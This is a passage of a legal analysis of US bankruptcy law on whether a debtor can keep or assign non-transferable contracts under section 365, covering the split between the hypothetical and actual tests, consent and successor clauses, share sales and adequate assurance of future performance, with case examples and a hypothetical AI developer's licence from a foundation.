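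The drafting history also suggests that a debtor in possession may keep such a contract. The 1978 text referred to a law that excused the counterparty from dealing with "the trustee or an assignee". In 1980 a House committee proposed the present phrase and explained that the ban on assuming a contract would not apply where the debtor was in possession and performance would be the same as if it had never filed. Congress adopted that wording in 1984. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the 1980 bill failed and its report discussed contracts for personal services. Still, Greenberg didn't discuss the report, and he dated the wording to a 1986 amendment that, according to Hardin, only removed superfluous words.

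In *Adelphia*, Gerber also argued that the hypothetical test makes section 365(f)'s exception for subsection (c) superfluous. A contract must be assumed before it can be assigned, so a ban on assumption would already prevent assignment. This objection has only modest force, because careful drafters often add a cross-reference to make sure that two provisions don't conflict. The actual test also makes a word superfluous, "assume", if it depends on reading "or" as "and". Hardin's reading avoids both problems.

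The hypothetical test is hard to justify by the purpose of (c)(1). Even the Ninth Circuit accepted that the provision is meant for cases where the identity of the contracting party matters, and that identity doesn't change when the debtor keeps the contract. Khorrami quotes the leading bankruptcy treatise, *Collier*, which calls the test "troubling" because it can prevent a reorganisation that would do the counterparty no harm. Defenders say the test respects a licensor's right to control its property, but Singer finds this difficult to maintain when neither the user nor the use will change. Their stronger argument is that Congress, not the courts, should correct a badly written statute. That argument works only if the statute is clear, and the disagreement over the condition suggests that it isn't.

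The *Footstar* reading seems the best of the three. It gives "or" its ordinary meaning, keeps the word "assume" from being redundant, and prevents the counterparty from getting out of a contract merely because the other side filed for bankruptcy.

### Two franchises in 2024

Two rulings made three months apart show how much depends on the court.

Hilliard Hotels ran a 94-room Hampton Inn in Sidney, Ohio, under a franchise agreement with Hilton. Hilton had demanded renovations to meet its brand standards. Hilliard had spent more than $1.5 million on them, but Hilton said Hilliard had missed the deadline. Hilliard filed for Chapter 11 and wanted to keep the franchise. Hilton asked the court to lift the stay so that it could terminate the agreement, arguing that Hilliard could not keep it because trademark law made it non-transferable.

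The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, had never chosen between the tests for a debtor that wanted to keep its contract. Its *Magness* decision on golf club memberships concerned a trustee who wanted to sell them. Khorrami was therefore free to follow *Footstar*, and she ruled for Hilliard in July 2024. She said the result was good policy, but that she chose it because it was the most faithful reading of the text. In her view, Hilton was trying to use section 365(c)(1) as "a sword instead of a shield". Hilton could still ask to terminate the contract over the unfinished renovations and unpaid fees, an issue she left for a later hearing. Other judges in the circuit may disagree with her, as a Michigan bankruptcy court adopted the hypothetical test in 2011.

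Pinnacle Foods, which had six Popeyes restaurants in California, also wanted to keep its franchises, and Popeyes also refused. In *In re Pinnacle Foods of California LLC*, Judge Lastreto (2024) had to apply *Catapult*. Pinnacle needed the Popeyes trademarks, and trademark law let Popeyes refuse a new licensee, so Pinnacle could not keep the franchises without Popeyes' consent.

Pinnacle had relied on a California statute that forbids franchisors to refuse a buyer who meets their usual standards. It argued that a law encouraging transfers could hardly be read as prohibiting them. Lastreto replied that the hypothetical test covers any possible buyer, including one who doesn't meet the standards, and Popeyes could lawfully refuse such a buyer. The statute therefore gave him a second reason to rule against Pinnacle.

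This makes the hypothetical test easy for a counterparty to satisfy, because almost any law that lets it turn away *some* buyer would do. In *Pioneer Ford*, by contrast, the First Circuit looked at the real Toyota dealer who wanted the franchise and asked whether Ford had good reasons to refuse. Oddly, the California ruling also means that Popeyes could refuse the company already running the restaurants without showing that it was unqualified, even though state law would make Popeyes accept a qualified newcomer outside bankruptcy.

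Lastreto acknowledged that for most such companies the franchise agreements "are the business", and that the test may let a hostile creditor control a reorganisation. He didn't defend the outcome as policy, and ended with a Latin maxim that he translated as "The law is hard, but it is the law." Pinnacle had essentially nothing left to reorganise, apart from a possible sale of the franchises.

### What the counterparty gains

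Suppose a drinks company has the only licence to sell a brand in one region. It pays the brand's owner $2 million a year, and the licence has five years left. The brand has become more popular, and a new licensee would pay $5 million a year. The company earns $6 million a year from the brand before paying the licence fee. It then files for Chapter 11 because of debts from another part of its business.

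| Result, per year | Company and its creditors | Brand owner |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps the licence at the old fee | $4 million | $2 million |
| The owner refuses and licenses someone else | nothing | $5 million |
| The owner consents in return for $5.5 million | $0.5 million | $5.5 million |

The owner has to accept the old fee until the licence ends, both outside bankruptcy and in bankruptcy under the actual test or *Footstar*. Under the hypothetical test, the owner can refuse and find a new licensee. If it does, it gains $15 million over five years, while the company's creditors lose $20 million. The $5 million difference is lost because the new licensee values the brand less than the company did.

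The two sides can avoid that waste by agreeing on a new fee between $5 million and $6 million. At $5.5 million, the company keeps its business, but $17.5 million passes from its creditors to the owner over the five years. The owner gives nothing new in return. Its risk of non-payment doesn't explain the increase either, because a debtor that assumes a contract must already cure its defaults and may have to give adequate assurance of performance.

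The choice also favours only the owner. If the brand had lost popularity and a new licence would fetch only $1 million, the owner would gladly let the debtor keep the licence at the old fee. The owner can therefore keep the contracts that favour it and escape the ones that don't, a choice section 365 usually gives the estate.

One can object, as with Haggen's landlord, that this isn't a windfall, because the owner may have accepted a lower fee at the start in return for the chance of receiving it. But the company's shareholders would benefit from that discount in good years, while its creditors would bear the loss in a bankruptcy.

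The owner's threat to refuse consent is less convincing if the licence is non-exclusive. A software company can usually license a new customer without ending an existing customer's licence, so if it refuses a bankrupt licensee, it loses $2 million a year and gains nothing to resell. It may still refuse because it hopes for a higher fee or because the debtor is a competitor. But if the debtor can show that it would close rather than pay more, an owner that wants money should eventually consent.

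### Keeping a contract by doing nothing

A debtor that the hypothetical test bars from assuming a contract may still be able to keep it. Mondaq's *Ride Through Revisited Again* points out that the debtor loses the contract only if it must assume or reject every contract by the time the court confirms its plan. Some courts accept that it need not. As DeMoss noted in *Mirant*, a Chapter 11 debtor may do neither, in which case the contract "rides through" the bankruptcy and binds both sides afterwards.

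Ride-through could have let Catapult keep using Perlman's patents, but only if Perlman had allowed it. A counterparty that wants to leave can ask the court to set a deadline for the debtor to assume or reject the contract, or to lift the stay. Under *West Electronics*, a court should lift the stay if the debtor has no power to assume the contract. Ride-through is therefore most useful when the counterparty is content with the contract or isn't paying attention. It also gives the counterparty less than assumption would, because the debtor doesn't have to cure its defaults during the case.

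### Attempts to settle the disagreement

In 2009, the Supreme Court declined to resolve the question in a Nevada case in which the lower courts had extended *Catapult* to trademarks. In a statement printed with its *NCP Marketing Cert Denial* (2009), Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by Justice Breyer, explained that the question was important for bankruptcy courts and for businesses trying to reorganise, but that this case was not suitable for deciding it.

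Kennedy criticised both tests. He wrote that the hypothetical test arguably "purchases fidelity to the Bankruptcy Code's text by sacrificing sound bankruptcy policy". Under that test, debtors could lose the patents and copyrights they need, and counterparties get a windfall because they can take back and resell rights they had already sold. The actual test might avoid these results, but only by departing from "at least one interpretation" of the text. That cautious phrase leaves room for a reading like Hardin's. Khorrami thought *Footstar* answered Kennedy's main objection to the actual test.

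In 2014 a commission of the American Bankruptcy Institute, a professional association, recommended that Congress let debtors keep intellectual property licences, even those the law would not let them transfer. Congress has not enacted this change, which would have reversed the results in *Catapult* and *Sunterra*.

The disagreement has continued since. In *Crivella*, in August 2025, a federal district court in Pennsylvania applied the hypothetical test but ruled against the licensor because the licence itself allowed some transfers. Jones Day saw little prospect of a resolution unless the Supreme Court or Congress steps in. The nursing home ruling of July 2026 didn't settle the disagreement, because that estate was selling its contracts, and both tests lead to the same question in a sale.

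### Where the company files

For now, a debtor's right to keep a non-transferable contract depends on where it files for bankruptcy.

| State | Can the debtor keep the contract without consent? | Main authority |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | No | *West Electronics*, which binds its bankruptcy courts |
| California | No | *Catapult*, which binds its bankruptcy courts |
| New York | Probably | *Footstar* and *Adelphia*, which are persuasive only |
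| Texas | Probably | *Mirant*, by analogy, and several bankruptcy rulings |

The law in New York is not fully settled. Jones Day lists no ruling on the question from the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from New York. Gerber called *Footstar* "plainly correct", but another bankruptcy judge could disagree.

Lastreto and others list the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, among the courts that use the actual test. Strictly, *Mirant* settled the matter only for insolvency clauses, but DeMoss described the circuit's earlier decisions on section 365(c)(1) as consistent with the actual test. Texas bankruptcy judges had also already been using that test for years, so a Texas court would need a good reason to stop.

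Singer advises lawyers to consider these differences when choosing a court. A company can usually file in the state where it is incorporated, has its main office or assets, or has an affiliate with a pending case. A debtor that depends on licences has good reason to prefer New York or Texas, but an AI developer incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco might be unable to file in either.

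If that developer filed in Delaware or California, the foundation could probably stop it from keeping their agreement, provided that copyright law lets the foundation refuse a new licensee for its evaluation software. If the developer needed the software, the foundation could offer its consent in return for something it wanted, such as an immediate copy of the model's weights, though the court would have to approve the deal. If the developer didn't need the software, its managers would probably reject the agreement anyway. The foundation can't use its veto to make the developer keep its promises, because those promises are in the agreement that the veto would stop the developer from keeping.

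## Consent written into the contract, and sales of the company itself

Section 365(c)(1) stops a debtor from keeping or transferring a contract only if the counterparty "does not consent". A counterparty that agreed in the contract to some future transfer may therefore have given up its veto, even in a court that uses the hypothetical test. A counterparty may also have no transfer to veto if a buyer acquires the debtor's shares, because the debtor keeps its contracts and only its owners change.

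### The licence in *Crivella*

In 2019 MeSearch Media Technologies obtained a perpetual, worldwide licence to use two software patents owned by Crivella Holdings. Neither company could assign the licence without the other's written consent, "except to a successor in interest or wholly-owned subsidiary", as Jones Day quotes the clause. In August 2024 several creditors, including Crivella, filed a Chapter 11 petition against MeSearch. They later asked for a trustee, and in September MeSearch agreed to the bankruptcy and the trustee.

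Crivella then asked the bankruptcy court to lift the automatic stay so it could terminate the licence. It argued that MeSearch had breached the agreement and that the estate could neither keep nor transfer the licence. The bankruptcy court refused, and in August 2025 Judge William Stickman of the federal district court in western Pennsylvania affirmed.

*West Electronics* required Stickman to use the hypothetical test, so he asked whether the law would let Crivella refuse to deal with a third party. Patent law usually would, because it bars assigning a licence unless the licence itself allows it. This one allowed assignment to a "successor in interest", and the bankruptcy court had adopted the creditors' repeated line that "if the License can be assigned, it can be assumed." Crivella argued that the phrase "successor in interest" excluded third parties that MeSearch did not control, according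 to Midpage's case summary, *Crivella Holdings Limited v. MeSearch Media Technologies, Limited* (2025). Stickman held that the phrase covered companies other than the debtor, so Crivella had already agreed to deal with such a company. The law therefore did not excuse it from doing so, and section 365(c)(1) did not apply.

The clause protected the estate even though a trustee was in charge, a situation in which the *Footstar* reading would not have helped.

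Crivella helped start the bankruptcy, which suggests a worrying use of the hypothetical test. A licensor that is owed money can join other creditors in a petition against the licensee, refuse its consent once the case begins, and so escape a licence it could not otherwise have ended. A successor clause gives the licensee some protection against this.

The courts decided only that Crivella had no grounds for lifting the stay, although Singer says they allowed the debtor to assume the licence, and Hayes and Taylor give a similar account in *Fractured Circuits*. The trustee would still have to ask for permission to assume the licence and deal with any breaches. Jones Day mentions no further appeal. The decision doesn't bind the bankruptcy courts in Delaware, but they also have to follow *West Electronics*, so a licensee there could rely on Stickman's reasoning.

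### Consent to a transfer and consent to keeping the contract

Sunterra had a similar clause in its software licence and lost. It had paid RCI $3.5 million for the software and spent about $38 million turning it into a system for managing timeshare exchanges. The licence allowed a transfer to a successor that acquired substantially all of Sunterra's assets, if the successor agreed in writing to be bound. Sunterra argued that by allowing this, RCI had also consented to the smaller step of letting Sunterra itself keep the licence.

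RCI replied that the clause was irrelevant, since section 365(c) applies "whether or not" a contract restricts assignment. Judge King rejected this because those words concern clauses that restrict a transfer, and this clause allowed one. But he accepted RCI's other argument, that the clause covered only assignment. Following *Catapult*, he treated assuming a contract and assigning it as separate events, so a debtor that wants to do both needs the counterparty's consent to each.

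On this reading, the transfer clause was worthless in bankruptcy, because RCI could block a sale to the kind of buyer it had agreed to accept by refusing to let Sunterra assume the licence first. King distinguished *Midway Airlines* (1993), in which the Seventh Circuit had relied on a contract that expressly provided for assumption and assignment in bankruptcy. But the bankruptcy court in *Crivella* pointed out that few companies would think to mention assumption unless their lawyers knew bankruptcy law.

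The Pennsylvania courts' reading fits the statute better. The ban applies only if (A) the law excuses the counterparty from dealing with anyone else and (B) the counterparty does not consent. King considered the transfer clause only as a possible consent under paragraph (B). His distinction makes some sense there, because (B) refers to consent to "such assumption or assignment". But the clause also affects paragraph (A). If it requires the licensor to accept a successor, the law doesn't excuse the licensor from dealing with that successor. Paragraph (A) is then not satisfied, so neither the ban on keeping the contract nor the ban on transferring it applies, whether or not the licensor separately consented to each.

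The clause in each case allowed only certain transfers, and the judges drew opposite conclusions from that. Crivella could presumably have refused a stranger who wanted the patent licence without the rest of MeSearch's business. In *Pinnacle Foods*, Judge Lastreto ruled against the Popeyes franchisee partly because the law let Popeyes refuse some buyers, whereas Stickman ruled against Crivella because it had to accept some. The words "an entity other than the debtor" could support either approach. Stickman's seems preferable because the exception is meant for people who care whom they deal with, and a licensor that has agreed to accept an unknown successor has little reason to object to keeping the licensee it chose.

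Singer advises licensees to ask for clear successor clauses, and advises licensors that care who uses their property to limit any wording that could permit a transfer. *Sunterra* still binds courts in Maryland, Virginia and the other states of the Fourth Circuit, so a licensee would be safer with a clause like the one in *Midway*, which would also let it assume the agreement in bankruptcy.

### When a competitor buys the shares

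Cambridge Biotech made HIV tests, which brought in about $14 million a year. In 1989 it exchanged patent licences with Institut Pasteur, a French research foundation that owned methods of detecting HIV-2, one of the two types of the virus. Cambridge Biotech filed for Chapter 11 in 1994. Its plan was to keep the licences and sell all its shares to a subsidiary of bioMérieux, a large French company that competed directly with Pasteur.

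Pasteur had good reason to object, as *Institut Pasteur v. Cambridge Biotech* (Judge Cyr, 1997) shows. Pasteur had already licensed bioMérieux to use the HIV-2 methods, but only in one product, and not in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Australia or New Zealand. Cambridge Biotech's licence covered any test kit it sold in those five countries and elsewhere. By buying Cambridge Biotech's shares, bioMérieux would gain access to markets that Pasteur had kept from it. Pasteur's licensing director testified that Pasteur would not have given bioMérieux, a competitor, a licence on Cambridge Biotech's terms.

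The First Circuit nevertheless approved the plan. Cyr reasoned that a corporation is legally separate from its shareholders. Cambridge Biotech had signed the licences and would keep holding them and making the same tests, however often its shares changed hands. So under the actual test, Pasteur did not have to deal with anyone new. In *Everex*, by contrast, the computer maker's plan would have moved its patent licence to a different company.

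Pasteur complained that this put form above substance. The complaint has some merit, since Pasteur's competitor would now control how Cambridge Biotech used the patents. But Cyr thought Pasteur's reading would end the licences whenever any shareholder changed. A court could avoid that result by treating only a change of control as a transfer, but it would be adding a term the parties had not agreed to.

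The parties also knew how to write such a term. Cambridge Biotech had insisted on a right to end any sublicence Pasteur gave to a company called Genetic Systems if control of Genetic Systems changed, through a share purchase or otherwise. Pasteur had not asked for a similar right against Cambridge Biotech. The agreements also allowed each side to share its licence with a company that controlled it. Cyr thought Pasteur should have foreseen a change of ownership and had chosen not to protect itself.

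A share sale avoids the ban on transferring a contract, but the debtor must still be able to keep the contract. Catapult's merger with Mpath would also have left the patent licences with Catapult, but the hypothetical test stopped Catapult from keeping them. Because courts use different tests, a plan that works in Boston may fail in San Francisco. In a court that uses the hypothetical test, the company can rely on the licensor's consent, either in the licence or given later, or its owners can sell the shares before it files for bankruptcy, when section 365 doesn't yet apply.

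### Mergers, empty companies and sales of assets

If the licensee merges into the buyer and ceases to exist, its licences have to pass to another company. Cyr contrasted share sales with this kind of merger, citing *PPG v. Guardian* (1979), in which the Sixth Circuit treated such a merger as a transfer of the patent licences. The parties can set a different rule in the licence. If they don't, a buyer that wants to keep the licences has good reason to leave the licensee as a subsidiary.

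A company that survives only in name may not be able to keep its licence through a sale of its shares. Alltech Plastics, whose case Cyr discusses, had moved from Chapter 11 to Chapter 7, stopped operating and dismissed its employees. Its trustee sold nearly everything except a patent licence. The case then returned to Chapter 11 under a plan to sell the shares to another company, which would use the licence. In 1987 a Tennessee bankruptcy court held that this was really an assignment, because only a shell was left. The court also worried about safety, because the buyer had shown no expertise in using the patented process to make containers for toxic materials. Cambridge Biotech, by contrast, had never stopped making its tests.

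The *Alltech* decision makes sense if the exception protects a licensor's choice of partner. The buyer of an operating business usually acquires the staff and methods that the licensor relied on, even if the managers change, while the buyer of an empty company acquires only the licence.

Many bankrupt companies sell their assets instead of their shares. The chatbot company Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wants to sell, license or otherwise dispose of all or substantially all of its assets. The next day, Knapp (2026) reported in *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* that Disney was preparing a $20 million bid for them. A buyer of assets has to take each contract by assignment. If the buyer wants a software licence that copyright law makes personal to Character.AI, it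 will need the licensor's consent.

An asset sale can still be attractive because it is often faster and lets the buyer leave unwanted debts behind. The Delaware court approved Character.AI's bidding rules on 4 November, about three weeks after the filing. Cambridge Biotech had to get a full reorganisation plan through the courts, and Pasteur's objections delayed the closing from August to October 1996. By then the company was telling the First Circuit that nearly half its employees had quit over the previous year and that nervous customers had begun to cancel contracts. If a business depends on its staff, a delay like that may hurt the buyer more than losing a licence would.

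### Clauses triggered by a change of control

A change-of-control clause, such as the foundation's third clause, lets one party end the contract or demand something when the other party gets new owners. Cyr observed that Pasteur had been free to negotiate such a clause, but he did not have to decide whether it would have defeated the bankruptcy plan.

The wording of section 365 suggests that it would have. Subsection (f) concerns assignment, and by Cyr's reasoning a sale of shares is not an assignment. A change of owner is also not one of the triggers for the ipso facto clauses covered by subsection (e). When a debtor assumes a contract, it accepts the contract's burdens, which would ordinarily include the counterparty's right to end it.

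A debtor can object that enforcing a change-of-control clause gives the counterparty much of what Congress took away when it banned ipso facto clauses. Shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy, so an insolvent company often reorganises by cancelling their shares and issuing new ones to its creditors. That changes who controls the company. If every important supplier had a change-of-control clause, the company could hardly reorganise without giving them all a right to end their contracts. The debtor could cite *Crow Winthrop*, a dispute over parking rights in which the Ninth Circuit looked beyond the wording of a clause that took effect when a building's ownership changed.

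That argument is weaker when only the shares are sold. The debtor in *Crow Winthrop* had assigned the contract itself, so section 365(f) plainly covered the transaction. A change-of-control clause also applies when a healthy company is sold, much as the clauses in *Lee West* let car manufacturers end a franchise when the dealer closed its showrooms for any reason. A court should therefore usually enforce an ordinary change-of-control clause. It would have much more reason to refuse if the clause applied only during insolvency, or if the counterparty had allowed earlier changes of control and objected only to the one in bankruptcy.

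A company can also try to deal with these clauses in its reorganisation plan. Plans often provide that the plan's transactions do not trigger change-of-control clauses in the contracts the company keeps. A counterparty that objects in time can argue that the court has no power to rewrite its contract. If the counterparty ignores notice of the plan, the confirmed plan may bind it, and it may lose a right it could have defended.

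### Contracts that nobody assumes or rejects

A company whose shares are being sold may also be able to let a contract ride through the bankruptcy, neither assuming nor rejecting it. Combining a share sale with a ride-through could suit a licensee in a court that uses the hypothetical test, because the reorganised company is the one that signed the licence and never asks to assume it.

An alert counterparty can object, as RCI did. In March 2002, about three months before the court confirmed Sunterra's plan, RCI asked the court to treat the software licence as rejected. RCI lost in two courts before the Fourth Circuit ruled in its favour in 2004, well after the plan had taken effect.

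A plan's wording can also rule out ride-through by accident. To avoid leaving any contract undecided, many plans provide that the company rejects every contract not on a list of those it is keeping. If the company left a licence off the list to avoid a dispute with the licensor, that licence would count as rejected. Ride-through also does not help a buyer of assets, who needs an assignment.

Sunterra also argued that section 365 did not apply because its licence was not executory. If so, the licence would have survived the bankruptcy unaffected, whether or not RCI consented. The bankruptcy court agreed, but the district court and the Fourth Circuit did not, because each company still had to keep the other's source code confidential, and King considered that duty important enough to make the contract executory. An ordinary confidentiality clause can therefore be enough to put a perpetual licence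 at risk if the company that paid for it goes bankrupt.

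## What a buyer must show before it takes over a contract

A counterparty that cannot veto a transfer can still argue that the buyer won't perform. Section 365 contains two rules on this point, which are easy to confuse because both use the phrase "adequate assurance of future performance".

### Past defaults and future performance

Section 365(b)(1) applies only if the debtor has defaulted, whether it wants to keep the contract or sell it. Suppose the developer is three months behind on the $2 million a year it owes the foundation, and the foundation has paid $20,000 in interest on a loan to cover the gap. To assume the agreement, the estate must pay the $500,000 of arrears and the $20,000, or show that it will do so promptly. It must also give adequate assurance that it will perform in the future. *Executory Contracts under 365* calls this "cure and assure" and says it leads to a fair amount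 of litigation and a great deal of hard negotiation.

Section 365(f)(2)(B) applies to every assignment, even if the debtor has never missed a payment, and here the assurance must concern the buyer.

| | Debtor keeps the contract | Buyer takes it over |
|---|---|---|
| No default | Nothing | Assurance that the buyer will perform |
| Default | Cure, compensation, and assurance that the debtor will perform | Cure, compensation, and assurance that the buyer will perform |

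The "nothing" in this table means that a developer that is up to date can keep the agreement without showing that it can afford another fifteen years of payments, because its insolvency doesn't count as a default. The foundation would have to rely on the rule that a court may confirm a Chapter 11 plan only if the plan is feasible, which roughly means that the company isn't likely to fail again soon. If a company has defaulted, the question of whether it can perform the contract overlaps with the question of whether its plan is feasible. In the case of Akron Thermal, which had a lease from the city, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Ohio (2009) considered the two together, asking whether the company would have enough capital to cure its defaults, perform the lease afterwards and still pay something to unsecured creditors.

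The Code doesn't define a "prompt" cure. According to SBLI's *Assumption and Assignment of Executory Contracts*, a paper for practitioners, courts look at the debtor's past finances, the harm its defaults have done and any unfair conduct by the counterparty, among other things.

In a sale, the buyer may have to pay the debtor's arrears. When the airline Kiwi transferred its operating agreement at Newark airport and its contracts for a reservation system, the bankruptcy court ordered the buyer to pay Kiwi's arrears and give its own assurance, according to the Third Circuit. A buyer that has to pay the foundation $520,000 will presumably offer about that much less for the business, so the other creditors bear the cost.

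A counterparty can also drop its claim for past defaults and still object to the buyer. Albertson's did this in *Fleming*, the dispute over the Tulsa grocery warehouse. The contract required Fleming to fill 96% of orders in each of eight categories of goods, and Fleming had never met these service levels. Albertson's withdrew its claim over these breaches, as Chagares notes, and argued only about whether the contract could go to the buyer.

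### A phrase from sales law

Chagares traced "adequate assurance" to section 2-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on business transactions that nearly every state has enacted in some form. Under the version in the Code of Virginia, a party to a sale of goods who has good reason to fear that the other side won't perform can make a written demand for adequate assurance. Meanwhile, it can suspend its own performance if commercially reasonable. If the other side doesn't respond adequately within a reasonable time, at most thirty days, the worried party may treat the contract as broken.

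According to the official comments printed with the D.C. Code, people in business bargain for performance, not merely for a promise "plus the right to win a law suit", and they need to be able to count on that performance before it falls due. A manufacturer may have to turn down other customers months before it learns whether this one will pay.

The comments also explain how much assurance is enough. If a reputable seller makes a defective delivery that the buyer can still use, the seller's promise that it won't happen again is normally sufficient. A "known corner-cutter" who makes the same promise may have to post a guaranty. But the worried party can't just insist that it is still unsatisfied. In one old case discussed in the comments, an oil seller heard false rumours about a customer's finances and demanded cash. The customer sent a good credit report from its banker. According to the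 comments, that report would ordinarily have been adequate, and the only real ground for doubt was that the customer had suddenly stopped paying early to get its usual discount.

When a contract is assigned in bankruptcy, the counterparty is entitled to assurance without first showing any reason to worry, because section 365(k) releases the estate from liability for later breaches.

### Proof that the buyer can pay

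The Seventh Circuit's decision in *Resource Technology* (2010) requires evidence that future performance is more likely than not, according to Clair's summary in *Illinois Investment Trust No. 92-7163 v. Allied Waste Industries, Inc*. The debtor doesn't have to guarantee it.

Resource Technology had exclusive rights to develop projects turning gas into energy at four Illinois landfills, according to the opinion on Justia. Its trustee wanted to assign those contracts to an investment trust, and the landfill owners objected. The Illinois State Bar Association reports that the trust had the same managers as the bankrupt company and very few assets, and that nobody explained where it would find the $3 million it needed. The Seventh Circuit thought the managers' record justified asking for more convincing evidence, and an extract in the Wisconsin Law Journal shows that it cited the comment about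 corner-cutters.

A new company can still meet the standard. Sears went bankrupt in 2018, and its former chief executive and other former managers formed a company called Transform to buy most of its assets, including a lease at the Mall of America in Minnesota that Transform meant to sublet. Chief Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in Manhattan reviewed the transfer of the lease in February 2020. Transform had agreed to place a year's lease payments, $1.1 million, in escrow with a third party. It had substantial financing, and its managers had long experience of marketing empty Sears stores. It also promised to follow every relevant term of the lease and to find a tenant for part of the space within two years. Nobody disputed that this met the ordinary standard of section 365(f)(2)(B).

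*Village Roadshow*, the 2025 dispute over film spin-offs, shows that a court may rely on money that nobody is legally bound to provide. The buyer, Alcon, could draw $39.6 million on a credit line from Bank of America and $15.39 million on another from JPMorgan Chase. It had to pay $18.5 million for the rights and might soon owe a share of the cost of one film, *Practical Magic 2*. The Smith family, Alcon's majority owners, had recently decided to put more than $40 million into that film. The family was not obliged to keep supporting Alcon, but a family member on Alcon's board testified that it would, and Warner Bros. offered no contrary evidence. Horan found this sufficient. He also noted that there was no evidence that Alcon had ever defaulted on a contract.

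The landfill trust and Alcon both depended partly on money they didn't yet have, but Alcon could name the people who would provide it, and they had paid for its films before. Alcon's obligations were also unusually easy to meet. Apart from *Practical Magic 2*, it would owe nothing for a film unless it chose to take part, and it said it would do so only if it could afford to. A company that took over the foundation's agreement would have to pay $2 million every year, without that choice, so *Village Roadshow* is only a rough guide to what a court would want from it.

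### Duties other than payment

Horan followed a 1983 New York decision in treating the buyer's ability to pay as the main question and non-financial duties as "less significant". That approach could hurt the foundation, which cares at least as much about the weights as about the money. But Warner Bros. had few non-financial duties to point to, and its objection on this point was about Alcon's separate lawsuit.

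*Fleming* is better authority on this point, and it binds Delaware's bankruptcy courts. The buyer, AWG, offered the same groceries at the same prices, but the transfer failed because AWG couldn't ship them from the Tulsa warehouse. Judge Chagares accepted that a buyer need not give assurance about every term of a contract, since a bankruptcy court can excuse some of them. It is hard to know which terms a court can excuse.

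The Third Circuit first tried to answer this in *Joshua Slocum* (1990). A shop's lease let either side end it after three or six years if the shop's annual sales fell below a certain level. The bankruptcy court let the trustee assign the lease without this clause. The Third Circuit reversed, calling the clause "material and economically significant". The landlord's rent depended partly on the shop's sales, and the landlord could use the clause to replace a tenant that sold too little.

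According to an article from the American Bankruptcy Institute, this left it unclear whether a term had to matter economically or only had to be material, until the court in *Fleming* made the test how important the term was to the whole bargain. Chagares compared the warehouse term to a clause making a deadline essential. A deadline has no obvious value in itself, but the parties can make it central to their deal, and missing it can be expensive.

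The facts supported Chagares. Albertson's was paying Fleming $210,113 a week, almost $11 million a year, towards the cost of running the Tulsa warehouse. AWG's ordering and billing systems were also incompatible with Albertson's systems, so changing warehouses would have cost Albertson's money even if grocery prices stayed the same. Chagares still weighed this against the interest of Fleming's creditors in selling a valuable contract. AWG itself had told Fleming to give up the warehouse lease. He might have found the decision harder if the warehouse had burned down instead.

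Courts are more willing to excuse a term if the counterparty would lose nothing substantial, as with the lease in *U.L. Radio* that allowed the premises to be used only as a television shop. In 2008 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware repeated the old rule that a debtor who takes a contract's benefits must also take its burdens, but added that courts won't enforce provisions "designed solely to impair" the power to assume or reject a lease.

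How the parties behaved before the bankruptcy is also likely to matter. If the foundation had a right to inspect the stored weights every year and never used it, a judge could reasonably doubt that inspections were essential. If it had inspected every year and made the developer fix what it found, a buyer that refused inspections would be in much the same position as AWG.

### Defaults that cannot be cured

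Some past breaches can't be put right. Suppose the developer promised to keep the weights of two models and accidentally destroyed every copy of one. The estate can pay for the loss if its value can be estimated, but it can't restore those weights.

The Code's exception for incurable nonmonetary defaults covers only leases of real property, and GovInfo's text of the Code limits that relief for commercial tenants. A tenant that closed its shop in breach of a duty to stay open must comply from the time it assumes the lease and compensate the landlord for the financial loss.

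Congress added this exception in 2005. According to the amendment notes in CustomsMobile, it also added a word to the subsection's list of defaults that a debtor need not cure. The list had included any "penalty rate or provision" connected with a nonmonetary breach, and a debtor could argue that "provision" covered nonmonetary duties in general. The text now reads "penalty rate or penalty provision", which makes that argument very difficult.

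A literal reading of section 365(b)(1) would be harsh for ordinary contracts when the breach was small. A developer that delivered one report a week late could lose a contract worth millions, and its counterparty would have the easy exit that Congress tried to remove by banning ipso facto clauses. A court could avoid this by requiring cure only of material defaults, in line with *Fleming*, but it would have to explain why Congress wrote an exception only for leases.

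The foundation still wants the promise to keep the surviving model, so it would usually do better to waive the default in return for something useful, such as an extra copy of the second file. The contract could also make some breaches curable from the start, for example by letting a late inspection make up for a missed one.

### What Congress wrote for shopping centres

The Code defines "adequate assurance" only for shopping-centre leases. The House report in CustomsMobile explains that a centre's owner often plans it as a single unit, and the mix of shops may matter as much as the rent each one has promised to pay. A popular shop brings customers to its neighbours, and the landlord may take a percentage of their sales.

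Under section 365(b)(3), a shopping centre landlord must have adequate assurance about the source of the rent, and that any rent based on sales won't fall substantially. Every provision of the lease still applies, including limits on how the tenant uses the space, and the transfer must not breach other agreements about the centre or disrupt its mix of tenants. In an assignment, the buyer's finances and operating performance must also be similar to the debtor's when the debtor first took the lease.

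Transform's evidence met the ordinary standard but failed this last requirement. Sears had signed its lease in 1991, when it was one of the biggest retailers in America. The bankruptcy judge, Robert Drain, found that Transform was not similar to the Sears of 1991 but approved the transfer anyway. Outside bankruptcy, the lease would have let Sears escape liability by transferring the lease to any company worth at least $50 million, and Drain thought Transform was very probably worth that much. He reasoned that a landlord who had agreed to that threshold in 1991 should accept it in bankruptcy.

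McMahon reversed. In her view, Drain had replaced Congress's test with a term of the lease. She also found no evidence for the $50 million. Transform's balance sheet was marked as a draft, and Drain had inferred the company's worth from lenders' willingness to finance it. McMahon pointed out that investors often put money into companies worth far less.

She did use the lease to interpret the rule about the mix of tenants, because Congress had not defined that phrase. Since 2007, the lease had let Sears close its store or sublet to almost any lawful business, so the landlord had no right to a department store in that space. A transfer to Transform therefore didn't disrupt anything the landlord could count on. The distinction is sensible because a court needs the contract to work out what a vague standard protects, but can't use it to lower a standard that Congress has defined.

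The Second Circuit (2023) agreed with McMahon that Transform had not given the required assurance. The mall's owner gained little from the ruling. It wanted the building back, but the Second Circuit (2024) held that the lease returned to the trustee liquidating what was left of Sears. In a 2022 settlement, Sears had already promised to help Transform obtain the lease or its economic benefits if the transfer was overturned.

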